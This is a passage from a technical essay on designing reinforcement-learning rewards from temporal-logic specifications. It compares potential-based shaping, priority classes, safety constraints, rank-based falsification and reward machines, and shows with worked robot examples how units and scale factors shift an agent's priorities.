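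The remedy is to set the potential to 0 at whatever state ends the episode, even if it ends only because time has run out. The two rewards are then 100 and 0 again. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that isn't enough, because the states just before the end can have different potentials too.

With a final potential of 0 and γ = 1, every run that starts 6 metres from the door collects 6 in shaping rewards, whether or not the robot arrives. Only the base reward distinguishes success from failure. If the designer measures the distance in centimetres, each of these runs collects 600, so the unit of the potential no longer affects which policy is best.

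The size of the potential can still affect learning. Müller and Kudenko tested an ideal potential, the best achievable future reward from each square, on a 25-by-25 grid. A learner converged quickly when all its estimates of future reward started at 0, but failed to converge within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

They also show that discounting can make individual shaping rewards misleading. If the potential is −5 and γ = 0.99, standing still earns 0.05, and a small step in the wrong direction can also earn a positive reward. An untrained agent usually has negative robustness, so a robustness-based potential is likely to cause this problem early in training.

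Some designs give up the guarantee. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps non-zero final potentials to speed up learning and relies on the rest of its procedure to recover the best policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful robot learning has used simpler added rewards that lack the guarantee.

*HPRS* adds the change in a potential based on ranked requirements to a base reward of 1 for states that meet the target. Its proof that this preserves the best policy uses γ = 1 and doesn't set the potential of the final state. The sum that Grześ derived shows that the final potential then remains in the total reward. In the driving task with seven requirements, this potential can be as high as 7, compared with a base reward of 1. The potential favours safe states close to the target, so the leftover term probably encourages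 the intended behaviour, but the proof does not cover this addition to the objective.

Qian and Mitsch removed the speeding penalty from the base reward and added the change in the safety monitor's robustness as a potential-based shaping term, with γ = 1. The trained agent obeyed the monitor, although the safety term would have given it no lasting reason to do so if these changes had cancelled completely. The remaining penalties may have been enough, or training may have stopped before the agent found a better policy. Mismatched discounting could also explain the result. If the learner discounts by 0.99 while the shaping term uses 1, each step leaves about 1% of the current potential in the total, which gives the agent a continuing incentive to stay where robustness is high.

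### A reward that keeps the final robustness

*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* uses the same cancellation for a different purpose. A temporal behaviour tree has STL formulas at its leaves and joins them with operators for sequences, parallel tasks, alternatives and repetitions. At step t, the main part of the reward is

α(γₛΦₜ − Φₜ₋₁) + β × (sum of the negative safety margins at this step)

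Here Φₜ is the robustness of the whole tree on the run so far, α and β are weights, and γₛ is the discount factor of the shaping term. There is no separate base reward, and the final Φ keeps its value. Over N steps, with later rewards discounted by γₛ, the total is

α × γₛᴺ × final robustness + safety penalties − a constant set by the first state

A further term rewards progress on every parallel task, so the weakest one doesn't mask the others. Its potential is 0 at the end, so it cancels and can only guide the agent. The first term remains and defines the agent's goal.

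Scale therefore matters as much as when the agent receives robustness once, at the end. With γₛ = 1, the delivery robot's best detour again depends on the unit used to measure its battery margin.

The weights α and β also set how final robustness trades off against time spent near a hazard. Suppose one robot stays put and ends 5 metres short of its goal, while another reaches the goal but spends some steps 1 metre too close to a hazard. Their final robustness values are −5 and −1. With the default weights α = 5 and β = 0.5, the second robot gains 20 from its higher robustness but loses 0.5 for each step near the hazard, so it scores higher if it spends fewer than 40 steps there. With β = 0.1, the limit is 200 steps.

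The paper tested these settings on two tasks, one on a grid and one with a point that accelerates in a plane. In both, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid hazards. The table gives the share of episodes that satisfied the specification, averaged over 20 training runs.

| Setting | Value | Grid | Moving point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on robustness (α) | 1 | 64% | 52% |
| | 5 (default) | 85% | 64% |
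| | 10 | 98% | 47% |
| Weight on safety penalties (β) | 0 | 85% | 0% |
| | 0.1 | 85% | 20% |
| | 0.5 (default) | 85% | 64% |
| | 1 | 85% | 72% |
| Shaping discount (γₛ) | 0.995 | 76% | 0% |
| | 1 (default) | 85% | 64% |

The standard errors are as large as 10 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the effect of β on the moving point is much larger. On the grid, β has no effect because a collision ends the episode before the agent receives any safety penalty. The factor α multiplies the entire reward there, so it cannot change which policy is best, but changing it still raises success from 64% to 98%. The scale of a reward can evidently affect how well an algorithm learns without changing the priorities.

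The learning algorithm discounted rewards by 0.995, so its total reward matches the formula exactly only when γₛ is also 0.995. The moving point never succeeded with that setting, which fits poorly with the theory. Discounting over a full episode of 300 steps shrinks the final robustness to 22% of its value, and an agent with negative robustness receives a small positive reward for standing still. Either effect might have held back learning.

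Chance adds a further complication. The paper proves that the probability of satisfaction is at least

(average total, without the constant) / (largest possible total)

If α = γₛ = 1, there are no safety penalties, and the largest possible robustness is 5, the bound guarantees a success probability of at least 20% for policy A and 40% for policy B. Their true success probabilities are 100% and 50%. The paper acknowledges that a policy with large margins and occasional violations can outscore one that always succeeds by a small margin. Clipping the final robustness at 1 would change the guarantees to 100% for A and 0% for B, so the average would better reflect how often a policy succeeds.

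### Checks for hidden priorities

A designer can find some of these problems before training by choosing a few pairs of behaviours, deciding which one in each pair is better, and checking whether it earns the higher total reward. Comparing the totals for waiting and delivering would reveal the problem with the robot that never delivers its parcel.

The same arithmetic gives the rate at which a reward trades one margin for another. This rate is the ratio of the margins' weights in a weighted sum and the ratio of their scale factors in a minimum. For the robot with a clipped margin, one delivery is worth 100 steps of safe waiting. A designer who would not accept that trade should change the reward.

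During training, the designer can log which predicate sets the minimum. If the delivery robot's battery margin is in percentage points, the log will show that clearance sets the minimum on most routes, which means the reward doesn't reflect the battery margin on those routes.

*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* uses a log of this kind to explain its average of 64% on the moving-point task. Eight of the 20 trained policies satisfied the specification in at least 90% of episodes, two never satisfied it, and the other ten fell in between. Among the 12 less successful policies, avoiding the hazard was the most common bottleneck. A designer can use such a log to find which requirement limits the score, but still has to judge whether that requirement should limit it.

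The designer can also retrain after changing one unit of measurement, much as Zhang and colleagues rescaled signals by powers of ten in falsification. The requirements stay the same, so if behaviour changes consistently across several training runs, the unit matters. The designer should also retrain with the whole reward multiplied by the same factor. If that changes the behaviour too, the cause may be the learning algorithm, as it was on the grid, rather than a shift in priorities.

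Finally, the designer can judge policies by a measure that none of them trained on. A shared measure is not neutral if it was one agent's training reward, like the baseline reward by which Qian and Mitsch compared their agents. Berducci and colleagues define a separate policy-assessment metric for each episode:

F = σ(safety) + ½σ(target) + ¼σ_avg(comfort)

The first σ is 1 if the agent met every safety requirement throughout the episode and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if it reached the target. The comfort term is the share of time steps at which each comfort requirement held, averaged over the requirements.

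A safe episode scores 1.2 if it misses the target and is comfortable 80% of the time, and 1.6 if it reaches the target and is comfortable 40% of the time. F is at least 1 exactly when the episode is safe, and at least 1.5 exactly when it is safe and reaches the target. F uses only the signs of the margins, so changing a unit cannot affect it.

These thresholds hold for single episodes but not for averages. A policy that is always safe and comfortable but never reaches its target averages 1.25. A policy that succeeds in 80% of episodes, crashes in the other 20% before reaching the target, and is comfortable half the time averages 1.325. The second policy therefore has the higher average, even though F ranks any safe episode above any unsafe one. *HPRS* also reports the shares of safe and successful episodes separately, which would show that the first policy is safe in 100% of episodes and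 successful in none, while the second is safe and successful in 80%.

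## Ranking or separating requirements instead of putting them on one scale

Some training methods, like the assessment metric F, avoid comparing the sizes of raw margins. They rank the requirements, treat some as constraints, or reward events instead of margins. This makes units matter less, but almost every method still uses a scale.

### Priority classes

Berducci and colleagues have the designer label each requirement with one of four keywords. "Ensure" marks a safety condition that must hold throughout. "Achieve" marks a target the agent has to reach once, and "conquer" marks one it has to reach and keep. "Encourage" marks a comfort condition that should hold as often as possible, but violating it never counts as failure.

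Every requirement gets a score between 0 and 1 in each state:

- A safety requirement scores 1 if its margin f is at least 0, and 0 otherwise.
- The target and each comfort requirement score 1 − min(f, 0)/l, where l is the lowest margin that can occur (a negative number). This gives 1 when the requirement holds and 0 at the worst possible violation.

The hierarchical potential multiplies each requirement's score by the scores of all requirements in higher classes, then adds the products. The agent's reward at each step is the change in this potential, plus 1 if the target condition holds.

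Suppose the delivery robot must stay a metre from the obstacle (safety), come within 0.5 metres of a door (target) and drive at no more than 1 metre per second (comfort). It can be at most 6 metres from the door, so l is −5.5 for the target. Its top speed is 2 metres per second, so l is −1 for comfort. At a safe distance from the obstacle, 3.25 metres from the door and driving at 1.2 metres per second, it scores 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.8 for comfort. The potential is

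1 + (1 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 1.9

If the robot comes too close to the obstacle, its safety score drops to 0, and so do the other two terms. The comfort term also counts for more as the robot approaches the door. A weighted sum with fixed weights can't do either.

In this formula, min(f, 0) still clips every margin at zero, and dividing by l is still range normalization. The division cancels the unit, because measuring the door distance in centimetres multiplies both f and l by 100. But the designer still has to choose l. If the robot works in a large building and l is −100, driving from 6 metres to 3.25 metres from the door raises the target score by 0.03 instead of 0.5. The target score is also close to 1 from the start, so driving at 1.2 metres per second lowers the potential by 0.19 instead of 0.1. This choice of l gives the robot much less incentive to make progress and more incentive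 to drive slowly.

### Equal weights within a class

The ranking does not order requirements within the same class. The potential adds the comfort terms with equal weight, so its value depends on how the designer divides up the requirements. The driving task in *HPRS* has separate comfort requirements for minimum and maximum speed but only one for the steering angle. Splitting the steering requirement into "not too far left" and "not too far right" would add a term to the sum without changing what counts as comfortable.

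Designers can use the comfort class for surplus margin that they would like but do not require. In one *HPRS* task, where one car follows another, avoiding a collision is a safety requirement and keeping a comfortable distance is a comfort requirement. The delivery robot could have "at least 1 metre from the obstacle" as a safety requirement and "at least 1.5 metres" as a comfort requirement. A route that passes at 1.3 metres would then be acceptable but not ideal.

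If two such wishes conflict, the result again depends on the exchange rate between them. Suppose the robot should also arrive with at least 57% charge, as a second comfort requirement. It can meet this wish only if its detour is at most 0.3 metres, and the clearance wish only if its detour is at least 0.5 metres. For simplicity, this example scores the trip as a whole. If the designer takes touching the obstacle and arriving with an empty battery as the worst cases, then between 0.3 and 0.5 metres the clearance score rises by 0.67 per metre of detour and the battery score falls by 0.18, so the best detour is 0.5 metres. If the designer instead takes 50% as the lowest possible charge on this trip, the battery score falls by 1.43 per metre and the best detour is 0.3 metres.

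Comfort can even outweigh the target. With five comfort requirements, as in the driving task, a state with a target score of 0.5 and perfect comfort has a potential of 1 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 4. A state with a target score of 0.9 and comfort scores of 0.4 has a potential of only 1 + 0.9 + 1.8 = 3.7. The potential therefore favours the state with the lower target score, although the target ranks above comfort. The extra reward of 1 counteracts this, but only once the agent meets the target.

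This method did well in the comparison with whole-formula robustness and weighted sums. *HPRS* also compares agents trained with and without the comfort requirements in the reward. Including them improved comfort in every task, which shows that the lowest class does influence behaviour. Some comfort conditions held almost all the time either way, while others held much more often with the requirements included. No run changed the worst values or the number of requirements in a class, so the experiments don't show how sensitive the agents are to those choices.

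### Limits instead of weights

A designer can also take safety out of the reward and make it a constraint. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) gives each safety requirement a cost of 1 when the agent violates it and 0 otherwise. The agent maximizes its reward for the target and comfort while keeping the expected cost of each safety requirement below a limit the designer sets. Since a violation ends the episode, the expected cost is roughly the probability of failure.

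This removes the need to compare metres with percentage points. Suppose the delivery robot's objective is to save as much charge as possible, and its position error has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, as before.

| Allowed chance of passing too close | Clearance margin to aim for | Charge on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 cm | 58.4% |
| 1% | 23 cm | 57.7% |
| 0.1% | 31 cm | 56.9% |

Changing the unit of distance or charge does not affect these results. The designer still decides how much charge to use for safety, but does so by choosing a probability, which other people can understand and dispute.

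Berducci and Grosu discount the cost, which reintroduces an implicit scale because a violation at step t counts as γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a robot that always crashes at step 300 has an expected cost of 0.049, which is within a limit of 5%. The limit therefore keeps crashes to about 5% of episodes only if episodes are short or the discount factor is very close to 1. A cost of 0 or 1 also treats a one-centimetre violation and a collision alike.

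The way an algorithm enforces the limit also matters. Berducci and Grosu describe two ways to enforce it when training on a learned model of the environment. One sends the agent into a state with a large repeated penalty whenever it exceeds the limit, and the size of that penalty again sets the trade-off between safety and the task. The other is Lagrangian relaxation, which adjusts the weight λ on the cost during training. If the designer doubles both the cost and its limit, half the old λ has the same effect, so the final trade-off need not change, although the speed at which λ adjusts might.

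The target and comfort requirements remain in a hierarchical potential, with the same clipping and division by the worst value. A limit on safety therefore determines how safety compares with the other requirements, but those requirements still depend on how they are scaled relative to each other.

Before adopting a new policy, Berducci and Grosu's main algorithm computes an upper bound on that policy's cost. It does this by taking episodes recorded with the old policy and reweighting them by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. The algorithm adopts the new policy only if the bound is no higher than the old policy's estimated cost. This guards against increases in cost, but if the old policy's cost is above the designer's limit, the algorithm can adopt a new policy whose cost is also above it.

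They tested the check on a simulated cart that had to stay near a goal and balance a pole for 200 steps, running each setting five times. With a suitable learning rate, an ordinary algorithm without the check also reduced violations and learned faster. With a learning rate ten times as high, the ordinary algorithm's costs fluctuated widely, while the version with the check improved steadily. These results are evidence that the check makes training more stable, but they do not test scaling, since a cost of 0 or 1 has no unit to change.

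### Ranking the attempts

Sato and colleagues also use constraints. To find inputs that satisfy several requirements at once, they make one requirement the objective and treat the others as constraints. Their search method draws a group of candidate inputs at random, keeps the best and draws the next group from around them. The method needs only the order of the candidates, so ranks can replace robustness values.

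In their example, a car must keep its engine at or below 2400 rpm, keep its speed at or below 60 and reach third gear. The rpm requirement is the objective.

| Candidate | Rpm margin | Speed margin | Gear margin | Ordinary robustness | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 1400 | 59.9 | −2 | −2 | 7 |
| Moderate throttle | −9 | 2 | 1 | −9 | 5 |
| A third input | −180 | 2 | −1 | −180 | 8 |

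Ordinary robustness favours the car that never moves, because missing third gear by two gears gives a numerically smaller violation than exceeding the engine limit by 9 rpm. The rank method adds up each candidate's ranks on the objective, the size of each constraint violation and the number of violated constraints. Moderate throttle gets the best (lowest) total, 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. Multiplying all the rpm margins by 1000 would not change any of the ranks.

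This method also clips the constraint margins, because their ranks ignore surplus. The speed margins of 59.9 and 2 both get rank 1. The objective is not clipped, but its rank counts only once some candidate in the group meets all the constraints.

Ranking still sets a trade-off between requirements, because one place on one requirement counts as much as one place on another. The difference between −9 and −180 rpm is one place, the same as the difference between −1 and −2 gears. The trade-off also depends on the other candidates in the group. Adding a candidate whose rpm lies between those of two others widens their gap on rpm by one place, which can change which of the two ranks higher overall.

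Sato and colleagues ran each method 20 times per task. The table compares the rank method with Breach, both run with the same optimizer code, and gives results for the best and the worst choice of objective.

| Task | Breach | Ranks, best objective | Ranks, worst objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third gear, speed at most 60, rpm at most 2500 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The same, rpm at most 2400 | 7 | 19 | 6 |
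| The same, rpm at most 2300 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Fuel controller | 7 | 14 | 10 |
| Wind turbine | 16 | 20 | 19 |
| Speed of at least 50 within 10 seconds, rpm at most 2700 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Speed of at least 100, then at most 65 at the end | 16 | 15 | 13 |

The last task involves only one quantity, so everything is in the same unit, and ranks didn't help there. The large gains came on tasks that mix quantities, which fits the explanation that ranks work by removing the scale problem. The choice of objective also mattered a great deal on the hardest task, where the method succeeded in 9 runs with rpm as the objective and in none with gear. Sato and colleagues recommend choosing the requirement that looks hardest to satisfy. A designer has to guess this in advance, so the "best objective" column is somewhat optimistic.

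Most reinforcement learning algorithms could not use these ranks directly, because they need a number they can add up at every step, and a rank exists only after a whole group of attempts has finished. A method that tries a batch of controllers and keeps the better ones could use the ranks more easily.

### True or false for every predicate but one

QB-robustness, which also comes from falsification, combines quantitative and Boolean (true-or-false) information. It uses the size of the margin for one chosen predicate and only the truth of the others. For a formula with two parts, where A is the chosen part, the rules are:

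| Formula | If B is true | If B is false |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | value of A | −∞ |
| A or B | +∞ | value of A |

"Always" and "eventually" still take a minimum or maximum over time, but every finite value they compare comes from the same predicate. The sign agrees with the truth of the formula whichever predicate is chosen. Changing the unit of one quantity cannot make it mask another.

For example, a car with five gears must stay below sixth gear and below a speed of 130. The gear condition always holds, with a margin of at most 5. Under ordinary robustness, this small margin hides the speed margin until the car is within a few units of the speed limit. With speed as the chosen predicate, QB-robustness is 130 minus the speed, so it falls as the car accelerates and guides a search for violations toward higher speeds.

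The search chooses a predicate by trying different ones and giving more time to those whose value it can reduce by the largest fraction, much as the bandit method does. Unlike the bandit method, it can handle nested formulas and formulas with more than two parts. In tests that multiplied one signal by powers of ten, its success rate hardly changed, while on some requirements Breach went from nearly always succeeding to never succeeding. The search helps less when every part of a formula must fail at once and all of them are hard to break, because then no single predicate is a good guide.

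QB-robustness would have a serious drawback as a training reward, because one requirement would get all the surplus and the other would get none. If the delivery robot's chosen predicate is clearance, its reward is d as long as it arrives with at least 20% charge, so the best detour is 4 metres and leaves no spare charge. If the chosen predicate is the battery, the best detour is 0 metres and leaves no spare clearance. Units make no difference to either result. The imbalance is harmless in falsification, where the search stops as soon as the sign changes. A designer would also have to replace −∞ with a finite penalty and choose its size, which would be another scale.

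### Paying for events and progress

Three methods published in 2026 do not use the robustness of the whole formula as the agent's reward. Two of them use a reward machine, a small set of states that records the agent's progress on its task. The machine changes state when certain events happen, and the reward depends on that change or on the current state.

In the April 2026 version, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues define events with short STL formulas. An event occurs when the robustness of its formula reaches a threshold β. Since the rest of the episode is unknown, the method computes lower and upper bounds on the robustness, and it can wait until the lower bound reaches β. The designer sets the reward for each transition. With several machines, the agent receives a weighted sum of their rewards.

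If β is 0, only the sign of the robustness matters, so units have no effect on when the event occurs. With any other threshold, they do. Suppose a machine rewards the delivery robot for finishing its trip with robustness of at least 0.5. With the battery in percentage points, this requires half a metre of spare clearance and half a point of spare charge. With the battery as a fraction, it requires half a metre and 50 points. The battery margin on this trip is never more than 40 points, so the event can't occur and the robot never gets the reward. Giving each requirement its own event and threshold would prevent this.

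The transition rewards and the weights of the machines also determine how requirements trade off against each other, but the designer states them explicitly. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues also add robustness values to the agent's observations. The units of these added values don't change the goal, but they may affect how easily a neural network learns from its inputs.

In August 2026, Bozkurt and colleagues instead built the machine from the complete formula. At each step, the agent's reward is proportional to the share of the machine in an "accepting" state, roughly one that is consistent with satisfying the formula. When the machine reaches an "and", it splits into copies that each track one part and receive an equal share. An agent can therefore earn partial credit for one part while another is failing, which prevents masking. But these equal splits still weight the requirements, because a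 requirement reached after two successive splits gets a quarter of the original share, while one reached after a single split gets half.

To decide whether a predicate holds, the machine treats the predicate's margin as a noisy measurement and converts it into a probability. In Bozkurt and colleagues' worked example, the probability is 0.5 plus the margin, limited to the range from 0 to 1. A position 0.1 inside the target region gives a probability of 0.6. If the same position were measured in units a hundred times smaller, the margin would be 10 and the probability would be 1. The width of the interval over which the probability rises from 0 to 1 is a scale factor, and margins outside that interval are clipped.

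In their experiments, Bozkurt and colleagues used a ramp that gives full credit for a goal only one unit past the threshold, and starts to count a danger as a violation one unit before the agent reaches it. The designer's desired surplus is therefore one unit. All the predicates used the same position signal, multiplied by a different factor in each environment to bring it into a suitable range, so the experiments did not test predicates with different units.

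The experiments include a rare controlled comparison of how a reward treats margins. One version of the method used the ramp, and another used only true or false. Across five environments, with five training runs each, the two versions generally satisfied the formula about equally often, but the ramp typically led to larger margins. On these tasks, then, rewarding the size of the margin mainly produced margins larger than the formula required, and was seldom necessary for learning to satisfy it. True-or-false values probably worked so well because the machine's record of progress gives the agent credit for intermediate steps. The experiments removed every other task reward, so they can't show how much of those rewards the agent would have lost by pursuing larger margins.

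The third method, which Jagabathula and colleagues published in September 2026, is the reward for staying inside a tube. For a box-shaped tube, it is

k₁ × (distance to the nearest side in dimension 1) + k₂ × (distance to the nearest side in dimension 2) + …

with negative distances outside the tube. The designer chooses the gains k₁, k₂ and so on, which work like weights. Suppose a robot is 0.1 metres outside the tube in position but 0.2 radians inside it in heading. With both gains at 1, the reward is still positive, at 0.1. With a gain of 3 on position, it is −0.1.

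A round tube has only one gain, but it measures a single straight-line distance across all dimensions. If a robot deviates by 0.3 metres and 0.4 radians, the distance is 0.5, inside a tube of radius 1. If heading is measured in degrees instead, its deviation is about 23, and the same robot is far outside the tube. Unlike with ordinary robustness, the choice of unit affects the verdict, because it determines which behaviours fit in the tube. The designer can avoid this problem by scaling each dimension before building the tube, but that again means choosing scale factors.

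### The argument over strict priority

Under a strict order of priority, no gain in a lower class can make up for a loss in a higher one. This is sometimes right, as in one of the *HPRS* tasks, where a cart has to carry a pole past a hanging obstacle. Keeping the pole upright is a comfort requirement, but an upright pole would hit the obstacle, so the cart must let it tilt. An agent that weighed comfort too heavily would never get past the obstacle.

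A strict order also forbids reasonable compromises. Suppose jerky driving raises the delivery robot's chance of arriving from 99.0% to 99.1% but spills every drink it carries. If reaching the target strictly outranks comfort, the robot must drive jerkily. The problem is worse for safety. Any moving robot has some small chance of hitting something, while a parked robot has practically none, so an agent that put safety strictly first would never leave its dock.

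The hierarchical potential doesn't lead to this result, because its order is less strict than it looks. It can justify risks that few designers who rank safety first would accept. Suppose a task has one safety requirement and no comfort requirements, and the final state's potential counts in the total, as in *HPRS*. Apart from the constant for the starting state, a successful episode earns 3 (a potential of 2, plus 1 for reaching the target), a crash earns 0, and waiting safely at a target score of 0.5 earns 1.5. The agent should therefore attempt the task whenever its chance of success is above 50%, even if every failure is a crash. If the designer instead sets the final potential to 0, waiting and crashing both earn 0, so any chance of success justifies the attempt.

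Priority classes have the advantage of stating their order openly. Anyone who reads "safety, then target, then comfort" can see what the designer intended and object to it, whereas the priority in min(d, 40 − 10d) is hidden, so nobody had to defend it. This openness makes mistakes easier to find, but it helps less when the agent's actual incentives differ from the stated order, as in the crash example. A limit such as "at most a 1% chance of collision" is better because it permits a compromise and states how large it may be.

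Sorting requirements into a few classes also leaves the designer to decide how requirements in the same class compare. *HPRS* reports good results with up to seven requirements, but acknowledges that combining many conflicting requirements into one number remains an open problem. It notes that self-driving cars may have to follow more than 200 rules. If these were sorted into three classes, most would share a class with dozens of others.
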